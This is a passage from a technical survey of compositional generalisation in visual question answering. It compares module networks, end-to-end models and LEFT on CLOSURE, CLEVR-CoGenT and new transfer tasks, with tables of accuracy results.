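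3. The module takes the image features x directly, rescales and shifts them, and applies a convolution (a filter that slides across the image): h₁ = ReLU(U₁ ∗ (γ₁x + β₁)). ReLU sets negative values to zero.
4. It repeats this on the result and adds the image features back in: h₂ = ReLU(U₂ ∗ (γ₂h₁ + β₂) + x).
5. It keeps only the highest value of each feature anywhere in the image. This is max-pooling, and it reduces the grid to a single vector.

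All modules share the filters U₁ and U₂. The "red" and "cube" modules differ only in their codes, and therefore in their multipliers and shifts. The main experiments used two rounds of steps 3 and 4 before pooling.

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the wide tensor was the older design's weakness. In CLEVR, the "or" module always receives the results of plain descriptions or spatial phrases, so it may come to depend on incidental details that these leave in the tensor. It may then fail on a CLOSURE question that gives it the result of a "same size as" phrase, which leaves different details. An output of 128 numbers has much less room for such details, and the module also needs them less because it has direct access to the image.

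In an appendix they tested two designs between the old and the new. One was the tensor-passing module with the image as an extra input. The other kept the new module's shared filters and multipliers but left out the max-pooling, so its output was still a tensor. Both fell short of their baselines on CLOSURE. This suggests that neither access to the image nor shared filters are enough to produce the improvement, and that max-pooling is probably its main cause.

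This is decent evidence, though the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the version without pooling also changes how modules use their input. In that version, the next module joins the incoming tensor to the image features, whereas the full design uses the incoming vector to set the multipliers. The unpooled version was also less accurate on ordinary CLEVR questions, at 94.8% against 98%.

Later results suggest that a narrow channel helps this family of modules but isn't necessary in general. The modules in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues, 2022) pass on a full set of image features and still reached 95.4% on CLOSURE with ground-truth programs. A narrow channel can also lose spatial information. If one feature responds to red cubes and has the values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 at three positions, max-pooling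 passes on only the 0.9. The next module can then detect that there is a red cube but not where it is, unless some other feature happens to depend on position. Vani and colleagues found that vector-passing modules did very poorly on their version of SHAPES, and they blamed the loss of spatial detail.

Splitting the system into more modules can also hurt generalisation. D'Amario and colleagues gave the vector-passing network separate image encoders (the layers that turn the picture into features) for different groups of functions, such as colours, shapes and counting. This improved generalisation in their other experiments but lowered the score on all seven CLOSURE tests, for example from 91.5% to 70.3% on "or" and from 86.3% to 65.8% on "and". CLOSURE was the only one of their experiments in which the layouts differed between training and testing. They tentatively suggest that more modules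 make more networks possible, so a network built for an unfamiliar layout can differ more from anything in training.

### Why tensors were good enough on SQOOP

Tensor-passing modules of the same kind, arranged in a tree, had correctly answered nearly all of SQOOP's questions about unseen pairs. Bahdanau and colleagues called the discrepancy between the SQOOP and CLOSURE results an intriguing question and left it open.

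The layouts probably explain much of the difference between the SQOOP and CLOSURE results. SQOOP has only one layout, so its relation module always gets the same kind of input as in training. In CLOSURE, a module can receive input from a kind of phrase that never fed into it during training.

The scores on the separate tests fit this account. Tensor-passing modules did well (98.1%) on "matching around spatial", where the steps after same_size are the ones that follow it in CLEVR and only the steps before it are new. They did worst on "and" and "or", where the result of a matching phrase goes almost directly into a module that has never received one. The comparison tests fall in between, with a loss of about eight points. In these tests, query_color comes between the matching phrase and the comparison and needs to pass on only a colour, which may remove much of the unfamiliar detail. Nobody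 seems to have tested this directly, for example by adding a second layout to SQOOP.

### Repair with 36 examples

Bahdanau and colleagues then asked how much a few examples would help. They continued training models already trained on CLEVR, adding 36 questions from each test, 252 in all. They repeated each new question 300 times and mixed the copies into the CLEVR training set, making up roughly a tenth of the total.

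This few-shot study had two versions for the program-based models. In one, the new questions came with their programs. In the other, they came only with answers, so the program generator had to find the programs by reinforcement learning, sampling programs and trying them out.

NS-VQA reached 100% on all seven tests when given the programs and more than 99% on six without them. The vector-passing network, which predicted its own programs, also reached its baseline on six tests, with or without supplied programs. With answers alone, for example, its accuracy on "or" rose from 64.9% to 92.4%.

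The exception was "and", where NS-VQA got 51.2% and the vector-passing network 40.8% with answers alone. Bahdanau and colleagues found that the generator gave the right programs such a low probability that the search never sampled them, so those programs never earned a reward and the generator had nothing to learn from. Even with the programs supplied, the vector-passing network reached only 87.8%, about 10 points below its baseline, so part of the problem was in its modules.

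MAC has no programs to search for, and it improved on every test where it had been weak. On "and" it rose from 63.7% to 93.0%, far above the program-based models that were given only answers. But it stayed 3 to 6 points below its baseline on "and", the two "or" tests and "spatial around matching", and more than 15 points below on the two comparison tests, where its runs varied widely. A program-based model tends to recover almost completely or not at all, depending on whether it finds the right program, while an end-to-end model improves steadily but only partly.

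### Later attempts

Vani and colleagues tested iterated learning, in which they repeatedly train new program generators, on CLOSURE. They supplied only 100 ground-truth programs, and kept the same modules throughout because retraining them for each generation would have taken too long. The vector-passing network's average over the seven tests rose from about 60% to 70%, while its accuracy on ordinary CLEVR questions hardly changed (96.0% to 96.4%). Its new average was within about five points of the generator trained on all of CLEVR's programs. Accuracy rose most on "or" and the two comparison tests, by around 20 points each, and fell on "and" from 40.0% to 33.5%. The standard deviations on the logical tests were around 20 points, so the changes there are uncertain.

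*Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (2020) describes GLT, a model that answers questions without writing a program. GLT represents the meaning of every phrase in the question, from single words to the whole sentence, as a list of soft scores, one per object in the image. It scores a longer phrase by combining the scores of two adjacent shorter ones. It can keep one set of scores, take the smaller score for each object ("and"), take the larger ("or"), or use a general function that also takes the objects as input. It considers every way to split a phrase in two and weights the splits by learned probabilities. Because no step requires a hard choice, the model can learn from answers alone, without programs or search.

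GLT scored 99.1% on CLEVR and 96.1% on CLOSURE, slightly better than the vector-passing modules with ground-truth programs. Instead of those programs, GLT had the help of an object detector trained on the annotated scenes of 5,000 CLEVR images. With the 252 extra questions, it reached 97.4%.

Three variants of GLT show what it depends on. All of them scored between 97% and 99% on CLEVR, so ordinary test scores would hardly have told them apart:

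- With only the general function, and no separate operations for "and", "or" and keeping one part, the CLOSURE score fell to 83.8%.
- With a conventional sequential encoder in place of the representations it builds up phrase by phrase, it fell to 83.5%.
- When each word's representation could take in the rest of the question, it fell to 87.5%, though with large differences between runs.

The last of these results supports the worry about the module of Hu and colleagues that took the word "right" from elsewhere in the question. Such context does no harm on familiar questions, but CLOSURE changes that context. By contrast, *Mind the Context* (2021) found that giving modules information about their context improved accuracy on CLOSURE by 11.2% over earlier module networks. The two studies start from very different systems, and context may well help modules that perform badly while hurting a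 model that composes well.

The GLT experiments also revealed a flaw in CLOSURE. In "Is there a cube behind the sphere that is the same colour as the cylinder?", the last phrase could describe the cube or the sphere, but CLOSURE's answers always assume the sphere. A model that consistently chose the cube would lose marks for a valid reading, so for this test the GLT evaluation scored each end-to-end model against both sets of answers and kept the higher score.

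Some more recent systems do not train on CLEVR. *NePTune* (2025) scored 92.65% on CLEVR zero-shot, against 36.05% for ViperGPT. CLOSURE measures something different, because it was designed to catch habits that a model picks up from CLEVR's sentence patterns. For a system that has never trained on those patterns, "the same size as" is no more familiar in a chain than next to an "or".

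## Known colours on unfamiliar shapes: CLEVR-CoGenT

CLOSURE keeps CLEVR's images and rearranges its questions. The older Compositional Generalization Test (CLEVR-CoGenT), released with the original CLEVR dataset, changes the objects but keeps the question patterns. It tests whether a system that has learned "red" and "cube" separately can answer questions about red cubes.

### The swap

CLEVR-CoGenT restricts the colours of cubes and cylinders and leaves spheres alone.

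| | Cubes | Cylinders | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar split (training and test) | grey, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan | all eight colours |
| Swapped split (test only) | red, green, purple, cyan | grey, blue, brown, yellow | all eight colours |

Systems train on about 700,000 questions from the familiar split, whose images contain 16 of the 24 possible pairings of shape and colour. The swapped split adds the other eight pairings but no new words. For example, the training images include many red cylinders, red spheres and blue cubes, but no red cubes.

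The familiar split still allows a shortcut for shape, though. Once a model can recognise spheres, it can tell cubes from cylinders by colour, because a grey object that isn't a sphere is always a cube and a red one is always a cylinder. It could answer every training question about cubes with a rule like "grey, blue, brown or yellow, and not a sphere". Shape is a weaker clue to colour, since a cube can have any of four colours and a sphere any of eight. Shape words should therefore transfer worse than colour words.

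### "Cube" fails and "red" mostly survives

In 2017, Johnson and colleagues got 96.6% on the familiar split and 73.7% on the swapped one with their tensor-passing modules. The best conventional network they tested got 80.3% and 68.7%. The modules were 16 points ahead on familiar objects but only five ahead on swapped ones, where they had no advantage on questions about an object's shape or colour. The program generator probably isn't the cause of the drop, because the question patterns don't change. D'Amario and colleagues later confirmed this by running tensor-passing modules on ground-truth programs, which gave 72.7%.

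The attention-map modules of Mascharka and colleagues did slightly better, with 98.8% and 75.4%. Their maps also showed what went wrong. In one image, the "cube" module marked the grey and blue cubes, missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder. The "brown" module found the brown objects correctly, including the cylinder, although the only brown objects in training were cubes and spheres.

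Mascharka and colleagues then measured how often the model identified each property correctly. For shape, the rate fell from 0.90 on familiar pairings to 0.22 on swapped ones. For colour, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. The shape words had come to depend on colour, while colour words such as "red", which Johnson and colleagues had worried about, transferred fairly well.

D'Amario and colleagues' published scores by question type for the swapped split suggest the same thing. The last two columns are versions of the vector-passing network with different image encoders. Scores are rounded percentages.

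| Question | MAC | FiLM | Vector modules, one image encoder | Vector modules, grouped encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is it? | 36 | 36 | 40 | 52 |
| Are they the same shape? | 92 | 97 | 89 | 79 |
| What colour is it? | 68 | 66 | 60 | 67 |
| Are they the same colour? | 79 | 78 | 74 | 80 |
| What material is it? | 87 | 87 | 85 | 88 |
| What size is it? | 86 | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| How many are there? | 69 | 73 | 70 | 71 |

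In the first two rows, the models rarely identify an object's shape correctly but usually judge correctly whether two objects have the same shape. The most likely explanation is that their mistakes are consistent. A model that relies on colour labels every swapped cube a cylinder and every swapped cylinder a cube, so two cubes still match each other and a cube still differs from a cylinder. Such a model would get only the spheres right on "What shape is it?" and score about 33%, since about a third of CLEVR's objects are spheres.

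Confusion about shape probably also explains part of the drop in the other rows. To answer "What colour is the cube?", a model must first find the cube, and if it picks a cylinder it will usually report the wrong colour. Accuracy drops less on questions about size and material because they have only two possible answers, so a model that picks the wrong object is still right about half the time.

### Scores after fine-tuning

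Both of these studies also reported results after fine-tuning, meaning some further training on the swapped split, which measure how quickly a system adapts.

Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from the swapped split, without programs. The modules' accuracy on that split rose from 73.7% to 92.7%, and about 10,000 questions were enough for them to learn the new pairings. The conventional network reached only 75.8%. But the modules' accuracy on the familiar split fell from 96.6% to 76.1%. The extra data contained only the swapped pairings, so the modules may have replaced one colour rule with its opposite. Johnson and colleagues thought that fine-tuning on both splits together would probably prevent this.

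After fine-tuning on the same amount of extra data, Mascharka and colleagues' model reached 96.3% on the swapped split and still scored 96.9% on the familiar one. Their abstract reports an improvement of more than 20 percentage points over earlier work on CoGenT, which is the difference on the familiar split after fine-tuning (96.9% against 76.1%). Without fine-tuning, the improvement on the swapped split was 1.7 points.

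### Later systems, without fine-tuning

Yamada and colleagues built their Transformer Module Networks from small transformers instead of the usual convolutional modules. The best version scored 98.0% on the familiar split and 80.1% on the swapped one, a gap of about 18 points. Its swapped score is still the highest among the module networks here.

*NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2025) compared three more recent systems. MDETR is an end-to-end transformer pretrained on 1.3 million image-text pairs before any training on CLEVR. LEFT uses a language model to write a logical program for each question and trains a small network for each concept. NeSyCoCo modifies LEFT so that all concepts share one network, which takes a vector representing the word as input. All three scored above 99% on the familiar split. On the swapped split, MDETR and LEFT both scored 76.2% and NeSyCoCo scored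 78.8%.

Kamali and colleagues credit NeSyCoCo's advantage mainly to a gentler way of combining soft scores. Their evidence comes from a different dataset, ReaSCAN, where they tested the system with its parts removed one at a time. They also call the CoGenT result state of the art, but other systems had already done better.

The table compares these scores with others, most of them collected in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). That paper lists MDETR at 76.7% on the swapped split, so small differences between papers mean little.

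| System | How it handles the question | Familiar | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | program run by exact rules | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Vector-passing modules | ground-truth program, learned modules | 98.0% | 73.2% |
| Tensor-passing modules, 2017 | program, learned modules | 96.6% | 73.7% |
| Attention-map modules, 2018 | program, learned modules | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| LEFT | program with soft logic | 99.5% | 76.2% |
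| NeSyCoCo | program with soft logic | 99.6% | 78.8% |
| Transformer Module Networks | ground-truth program, learned modules | 98.0% | 80.1% |
| LR-Capsule | follows the question's grammatical parse | 98.1% | 85.6% |
| MDETR | end-to-end | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| FiLM | end-to-end | 98.3% | 78.8% |
| ViLT | end-to-end | 98.2% | 83.3% |
| LXMERT | end-to-end | 99.1% | 86.7% |

The right program gave modular systems a large advantage on SQOOP and CLOSURE, but it doesn't seem to on CoGenT. The end-to-end models do at least as well there, and the best of them, LXMERT, beats every system that uses a program. This makes sense if the failure lies in perception, because a correct instruction to find the cubes doesn't help a module that can't recognise them. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of visual benchmarks, lists stronger supervision of programs among the remedies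 that reduce the failure on CoGenT. Vector-passing modules scored 73.2% with ground-truth programs throughout, which suggests that this remedy has a limited effect.

NS-VQA had the best score on the familiar split and the worst on the swapped one. If it mislabels a red cube as a cylinder, its exact rules carry that error into every later step. Soft scores may limit the damage a little, since other evidence can still outweigh an uncertain label.

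### Where colour gets into shape

In all the module networks here, the modules take features (lists of numbers) from an image encoder as input, not the image itself. The vector-passing network, for example, takes features from ResNet-101, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and passes them through two further layers trained on CLEVR. If those layers mix colour and shape into the same numbers, the features are called entangled, and every module that uses them receives the mixture.

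D'Amario and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying how finely they divided module networks. Their networks have an image encoder, middle modules that carry out the program, and a classifier that turns the result into an answer. Each of these stages can have one part shared by all tasks, one for each group of related tasks (such as everything to do with colour), or one for each task (such as finding green things).

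D'Amario and colleagues built a new dataset, VQA-MNIST, for most of these comparisons. Its objects are handwritten digits (ten values) that vary in colour (five), size (three) and brightness (three), giving 21 attribute values and 450 combinations. They trained each network on a limited set of combinations and tested it on others, with yes-or-no questions about a single object, one of two objects, whether two objects share a property, and their positions. Every training set had 210,000 examples, however many combinations it covered. All the networks scored close to 100% on familiar combinations.

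The next table shows the results on unfamiliar ones. For VQA-MNIST it ranks the networks, which differ by up to about 15 points. The SQOOP column uses the harder version with two characters per image.

| Image encoder | Middle modules | Classifier | VQA-MNIST | SQOOP | CoGenT, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one shared | one shared | one shared | lowest | 84% | 73.2% |
| one shared | one per task | one shared | well below the best | 88.5% | 72.7% |
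| one shared | one per group | one per group | well below the best | | |
| one per task | one per task | one per task | below the best | | |
| one per group | one shared | one shared | joint best | | 77.3% |
| one per group | one per group | one per group | joint best | | |

Dividing the image encoder by group helped more than dividing both later stages by group, and dividing the classifier alone brought no benefit. A separate encoder for each task did worse than one per group but better than a single shared encoder. Perhaps a shared encoder helps the network learn what colour is from both "red" and "green", while "red" and "cube" are better learned with separate encoders.

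For CoGenT, D'Amario and colleagues used the same eight grouped encoders that lowered the vector-passing network's scores on CLOSURE. Here the encoders raised the swapped score from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered the familiar one from 98.0% to 94.4%. The gain was largest on "What shape is it?", where the shortcut does the most harm and accuracy rose from 40% to 52%. But accuracy on "Are they the same shape?" fell from 89% to 79%. That drop is easier to explain if the network's shape errors had become less consistent than if it had simply become better at recognising shape.

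Entangled features are therefore part of the problem, which separate encoders partly fix. The remaining 17-point gap probably has to do with the colour shortcut. Colour predicts shape in the training images, so even an encoder used only for shape questions can learn to rely on colour. All eight encoders also start from the same ResNet-101 features, which may already mix colour and shape.

The choice of image network can matter a great deal. In a CLEVR experiment in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), many networks scored 100% on familiar data, but their averages on unfamiliar data ranged from 24.9% to 99.3%. Three of the networks were tested both with and without pretraining on other images, and in each case the pretrained version did worse (ResNet-101 scored 35.8% with pretraining and 69.6% without). These averages are rough because results varied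 so much between runs, but they don't suggest that pretraining reliably improves performance on unfamiliar data.

### More data or more varied data

A larger training set does not seem to help. When D'Amario and colleagues gave their networks ten times as many VQA-MNIST examples with the same combinations, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations did not improve. It did improve when the training examples covered more varied combinations.

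Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, studied the same question on CLEVR. They built CLEVR-HOPE, which holds out one pair of attribute values at a time, such as "rubber cylinder". It has 29 of these pairs, each with its own training set of 560,000 questions. CLEVR-HOPE removes the pair from both images and questions, whereas CoGenT restricts only the images, so its training questions can still mention red cubes. CLEVR-HOPE also includes very simple questions about whether an object fits a description, on which always answering "no" would score 75% for the held-out pair.

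The experiments tested two versions of LXMERT, one pretrained and one trained from scratch, and also tested tensor-passing modules on six of the pairs. With enough data, over 93% of the combinations of model and held-out pair scored above 75% on the simple questions, so the models generalised to some degree. But they still did worse on held-out pairs than on familiar ones, and more data did not close the gap. For LXMERT, the gap settled at 5 to 6 points on ordinary questions and 6 to 8 on the simple ones. For the modules, the gap on simple questions widened as the data grew.

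The gap shrank as attribute diversity rose, which Berlot-Attwell and colleagues define as the number of possible combinations of the two kinds of attribute involved. CLEVR has two materials, eight colours and three shapes, so "rubber cylinder" has a diversity of 2 × 3 = 6 and "cyan cylinder" has 8 × 3 = 24. For LXMERT, the gap levelled off at 7 to 14 points at a diversity of 6, but was usually close to zero at 16 or more. The gap shrank even though the training set stayed the same size, which left fewer examples of each combination at higher diversity. The tensor-passing modules also had smaller gaps at higher diversity on ordinary questions, though their results on simple questions were noisier.

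This evidence does not distinguish the effect of diversity from that of attribute type, because every pair with a diversity of 24 combines colour and shape, and every pair with a diversity of 4 combines size and material. Colour may be easier to separate from other properties regardless of diversity. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that size and material differ somewhat in how well they transfer, although each has two values. LXMERT also relies on a pretrained object detector, which may already have learned something about shape.

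Most systems lose 15 points or more on CoGenT, even though it also holds out pairings of colour and shape, the most diverse kind. The difference from this result probably comes from which pairings are missing. Holding out only "cyan cylinder" leaves cyan cubes and cyan spheres, and cylinders in seven other colours, so colour is a poor guide to shape. CoGenT removes eight pairings, chosen so that colour alone separates cubes from cylinders. Generalisation seems to depend on how far the remaining combinations rule out such shortcuts, and the number of combinations is only a rough measure of that.

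### Supplying the missing pairs

Another option is to change the training data, as Akyürek and Andreas (2022) did in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* without altering the model. Suppose a training image shows a yellow cube and a green cylinder, with the question "What colour is the cube?" and the answer "yellow". Exchanging yellow and green throughout the image, question and answer gives a green cube, a yellow cylinder and the answer "green". The new example is also valid, and both its objects have colour and shape combinations from the swapped split.

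The formal argument assumes that an example's validity depends on only two things: the type of each symbol (colour word, shape word and so on) and which symbols mean the same thing, such as the word "yellow" and a yellow patch. Write τ(x) for the type of a symbol x, and let ε(x, x′) be 1 if two symbols match in meaning and 0 if they don't. A replacement rule f is safe if, for all symbols,

τ(f(x)) = τ(x) and ε(f(x), f(x′)) = ε(x, x′)

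Applying f to a valid example gives another valid example, because f changes nothing that validity depends on. Swapping yellow and green everywhere meets both conditions. Replacing green with yellow does not, because two objects that used to differ in colour now match. The correct answer to "How many yellow things are there?" might then change from 1 to 2 while the stored answer stays at 1.

The procedure finds these rules from the training data:

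1. An autoencoder turns each image into a 16 × 16 grid of codes from a list of 32. Many codes end up standing for a colour.
2. A statistical method from machine translation finds which codes tend to occur with which words.
3. Words that appear in the same contexts, such as "yellow" and "green", get the same type.
4. During training, the system picks two words of the same type and exchanges them, along with their image codes.

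A plain transformer scored 73.3% on the swapped split, compared with 84.4% with one-way replacement and 85.9% with full exchange. Accuracy improved most on questions about an object's property, from 64.4% to 85.2%. The difference between the two methods was clearest on counting, where replacement scored 76.7% and exchange 80.1%. Under the formal argument, replacement should produce wrong answers on counting questions. Accuracy on ordinary CLEVR questions fell slightly, from 93.6% to 92.0%.

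This is a considerable gain for a model without modules or programs, but it changes what the test measures. The model now trains on yellow cylinders and green cubes, or at least on codes that represent them, so these combinations are no longer unfamiliar at test time. The generalisation comes from the exchange procedure, which assumes that colours are interchangeable and depends on codes that separate colour from other properties. Akyürek and Andreas point out that if one code stands for both a colour and a texture, the two remain linked in the new examples.

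Du and colleagues try to separate the concepts inside their model, DEAL, a transformer that represents each word as one vector and each object as five. They add two objectives to ordinary training on answers.

The first aims at disentangled features, meaning that each vector should represent one concept regardless of the others. The system keeps one vector zᵢ and replaces the rest with vectors from other examples. It then decodes the result and encodes it again to get a new version ẑᵢ of zᵢ. Training penalises the squared distance ‖ẑᵢ − zᵢ‖², so the penalty is high if the vector for "cube" changes when the colour vector does.

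The second objective is closer to the exchange procedure. The system replaces some of one example's vectors with those of another and measures what fraction of the difference between the two examples this accounts for. The model's output should move the same fraction of the way from the first example's output to the second's. This exposes the model to new combinations of features during training.

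| Training objectives | Familiar | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98.2% | 84.3% |
| Answers and disentangling | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| Answers and recombined features | 98.8% | 87.1% |
| All three | 99.2% | 88.2% |

Disentangling alone added only 0.9 points, about the size of the variation between runs, while recombining features added 2.8. Most of DEAL's lead over the module networks came from its basic transformer, which scored 84.3% without either objective. Du and colleagues stress that DEAL trains on answers alone, without programs or the large-scale pretraining behind LXMERT. But it starts from a pretrained language model and a pretrained object detector, which may account for some of the basic transformer's score.

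DEAL's 88.2% is the highest zero-shot score among these systems, but it is 11 points below DEAL's score on familiar objects. DEAL still makes errors on some questions, including counting questions and questions with several reasoning steps. Du and colleagues attribute these errors to the transformer, which processes every question in the same way however long it is, and suggest training a module network with their two objectives.

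## Known concepts in new kinds of task: LEFT

The tests so far used new questions of the same general kind as those in training. People can also use the words they know in quite different tasks. Someone who can answer questions about red cubes can point to one when asked, or use the description as a clue in a puzzle. *What's Left?* (Hsu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of transfer with LEFT (Logic-Enhanced Foundation Model), which learned its concepts from CLEVR questions and then attempted three other kinds of task without further training.

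### How LEFT divides the work

LEFT uses a large language model, GPT-3.5, to translate each question into a program in first-order logic, a notation for making statements about objects with variables, concepts and operators such as "and", "there exists" and "for all". A fixed executor runs the program using scores from small neural networks, one for each concept.

The language model doesn't see the image, and Hsu and colleagues did not train it for the task. They gave it the rules of the notation and a few simple examples about things like apples and cakes, which do not occur in any of the test data. They also instructed it to restate the question in simpler words before writing the program.

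LEFT takes concept names from the language model's programs instead of a fixed list, and creates a network for each one. A property such as red(x) gets a network that reads the features of one object, and a relation such as left(x, y) gets one that reads the features of a pair. In a scene with N objects, a property therefore produces N scores and a relation produces an N × N table. Concept networks read only object features, so unlike the search module of Hu and colleagues, they can't use information from the rest of the question.

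LEFT answered 99.6% of ordinary CLEVR questions correctly. With a tenth of the training data it reached 94.1%, against 67.3% for MAC and 54.1% for the attention-map modules of Mascharka and colleagues. LEFT had CLEVR's ground-truth programs for this, and its operators need no training, so it only had to learn the concepts.

Hsu and colleagues used the same language model and executor for 3D scenes, recordings of human movement and a robot arm, but trained new concept networks in each domain. LEFT therefore reuses concept names and logic across domains, but not the meanings it learned. For example, it uses one network for "left" in pictures and another for "left" in 3D rooms.

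### The executor's rules

The concept networks produce raw scores, known as logits. A positive score means that an object probably fits the concept, and a negative one that it probably doesn't. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns a raw score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 3 becomes 0.95. These are the main rules:

| Operator | Meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
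| exists | at least one object fits | take the largest score |
| for all | every object fits | take the smallest score |
| and | both conditions hold | for each object, take the smaller of the two scores |
| or | at least one condition holds | for each object, take the larger of the two scores |
| not | the condition fails | reverse the sign of the score |
| iota | the object that fits | give object i the weight e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) |
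| count | how many objects fit | add up σ(sᵢ) over all objects |
| equal | two numbers a and b match | σ(8 × (0.25 − \|a − b\|)) |

Iota represents "the" in a phrase like "the sphere". It applies the softmax function to the objects' scores, producing weights that add up to one, with the largest weight on the highest score. Unlike CLEVR's "unique", iota never raises an error. If two objects look equally like spheres, each gets a weight of about a half, and "left of the sphere" becomes an average of being left of each.

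These rules have no trainable parameters, but gradients can pass through all of them, so errors in the answer can still be used to train the concept networks. In NeSyCoCo, Kamali and colleagues later changed some of these rules.

### One program on three objects

Suppose a scene contains a cube A on the left, a sphere B in the middle and another cube C on the right. The question "Is there a cube left of the sphere?" becomes:

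exists(x, cube(x) and left(x, iota(y, sphere(y))))

The concept scores below are invented, but the rest follows from the rules.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| sphere(y) | −4 | 5 | −3 |
| iota: weight as "the sphere" | 0.0001 | 0.9995 | 0.0003 |
| left(x, the sphere) | 4.0 | −5.0 | −4.0 |
| cube(x) | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| and: the smaller of the last two rows | 3 | −5 | −4 |
| exists: the largest of these | 3 | | |

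For the third row, the "left" network scores every pair of objects. The executor then uses the iota weights to average each object's scores over its possible partners, so the result depends almost entirely on the object's relation to B. The final score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 for "yes".

The table also shows how LEFT can learn a concept from answers alone. The final score is A's cube score, because "and" picked the smaller of A's two scores and "exists" picked A. If the correct answer is "yes", training will push the "cube" network to score A higher and won't change the other concept networks.

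LEFT can use the same scores to answer "Are there as many cubes as spheres?" The count of cubes is σ(3) + σ(−4) + σ(2) = 0.95 + 0.02 + 0.88 = 1.85, and the count of spheres is 1.06. They differ by 0.79, so the equality rule gives σ(8 × (0.25 − 0.79)), or about 0.01, which means "no". Even two identical counts get only σ(2) = 0.88. The counts are rarely whole numbers, because objects that don't fit still add small amounts, so the rule treats a difference of less than 0.25 as a probable match.

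### Three tasks that were not in training

Hsu and colleagues wrote 100 test examples for each of three tasks, using CLEVR images and CLEVR's vocabulary.

In the referring task, LEFT has to pick out an object from a description, such as "Find the cube that is left of the sphere", rather than answer with a word. In the puzzles, it has to find four objects that together satisfy four descriptions and three relations. No description is enough to identify its object, but only one choice of four objects satisfies all the descriptions and relations. The matrix problems imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern in a grid. A text describes eight of the nine cells, and LEFT has to decide whether the image contains an object that would fit the ninth.

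The table also includes two systems that write programs for ready-made vision models, and OpenFlamingo, a general vision-language model that received eight worked examples.

| System | Referring | Puzzles | Matrix problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT, ground-truth programs | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| LEFT, programs by GPT-3.5 | 94% | 75% | 87% |
| VisProg | 35% | 27% | 51% |
| ViperGPT | 8% | 34% | 4% |
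| OpenFlamingo | cannot return an object | 57% | 52% |

With ground-truth programs, LEFT made eight errors in 300 examples, some of which may be due to wrong answers in the dataset. When Kamali and colleagues ran NeSyCoCo on the puzzles, it scored 95%, and a manual check showed that the dataset's answers were wrong in all five cases counted as errors.

With GPT-3.5's programs, LEFT made 44 errors instead of eight. Hsu and colleagues describe the drops as small, which is fair for the referring task but less so for the puzzles, where accuracy fell by 17 points to 75%. With 100 examples, that 75% is uncertain by about eight points either way, but the gap is too large to be chance. LEFT can detect a program with invalid syntax and request another, but it can't detect a valid program that means the wrong thing.

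### Why VisProg and ViperGPT failed

Like LEFT, VisProg and ViperGPT use a language model to write programs. But their programs call pretrained vision models, which the two systems have no way to train on CLEVR.

Hsu and colleagues found two causes of the low scores. When questions were complex, the language model often produced code that would not run. On the matrix problems, only 40% of ViperGPT's programs ran, and 10% of those gave the right answer, which accounts for its score of 4%. The vision models were also inaccurate on CLEVR images, especially for relations such as "to the right of", which the systems' fixed set of functions did not include. LEFT had learned that relation from CLEVR questions.

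In *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example of a program that runs but is wrong. For the question "Do both the people have the same gender", the language model's script located the people in the picture, then cut out the person with the highest detection score twice, so it compared a girl with herself. Their system, VLAgent, checks each script for non-existent modules and logical errors like this one, and repairs it before running it. On four benchmarks of questions about images, it beat earlier systems that need no training by 3% to 40%.

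The notation also affects whether programs run. *NePTune* used GPT-4o to write programs for several systems and measured how many ran without error on questions about CLEVR scenes. In LEFT's logical notation, 64% did, against 95% for ViperGPT's Python and 97% for NePTune's. Language models have seen a great deal of Python and very little of LEFT's notation. Many of ViperGPT's programs ran but still failed because they picked objects by a fixed position in a list.

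### What transferred and what came ready-made

LEFT's results are good evidence that it reused its concepts. The "cube" network that learned from questions like "How many cubes are there?" worked unchanged in programs that had to return an object or assign four objects to four roles. The tensor-passing modules had much more trouble on CLOSURE, even though it was a smaller change from their training.

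The tasks differ in how much they require of the executor, though. In the matrix problems, the language model works out the missing object from the text. If its answer for the ninth cell is a small red cube, the executor only has to check whether the image contains one, as it already does for some of CLEVR's training questions. The referring task is also close to training, because CLEVR programs often find an object before reporting its colour or shape, and the only new part is that the program stops after finding the object.

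The puzzles are the hardest test. Each can be written as a program with four nested "exists" steps. In a scene of ten objects, the executor then scores each of the 10⁴ = 10,000 ways to fill the four roles by the weakest of its seven conditions and keeps the best. LEFT never ran such a program in training, but it could run one immediately because the rules for "exists" and "and" work the same way however many variables a program has.

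But LEFT didn't learn those rules, because Hsu and colleagues wrote them into the executor. Its ability to turn an unfamiliar task into logic came from GPT-3.5's training on text. LEFT learned its concepts from images, and the new tasks did not test those concepts much. Hsu and colleagues built their own referring task because an existing one, CLEVR-Ref+, uses words like "first" and "second" that CLEVR lacks. The images also follow CLEVR's usual mix of shapes and colours. LEFT did much worse on CoGenT, which changes that mix.

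### Learning to recognise things without learning to reason

LEFT therefore can't show whether reasoning would have emerged if its designers had not supplied it. Shahid and Rothe (2026) address that question in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*. Grounding means connecting symbols to what a system perceives, such as the symbol 7 to images of handwritten or printed sevens. The paper examines whether a system that has learned to do this can then reason with the symbols in new ways.

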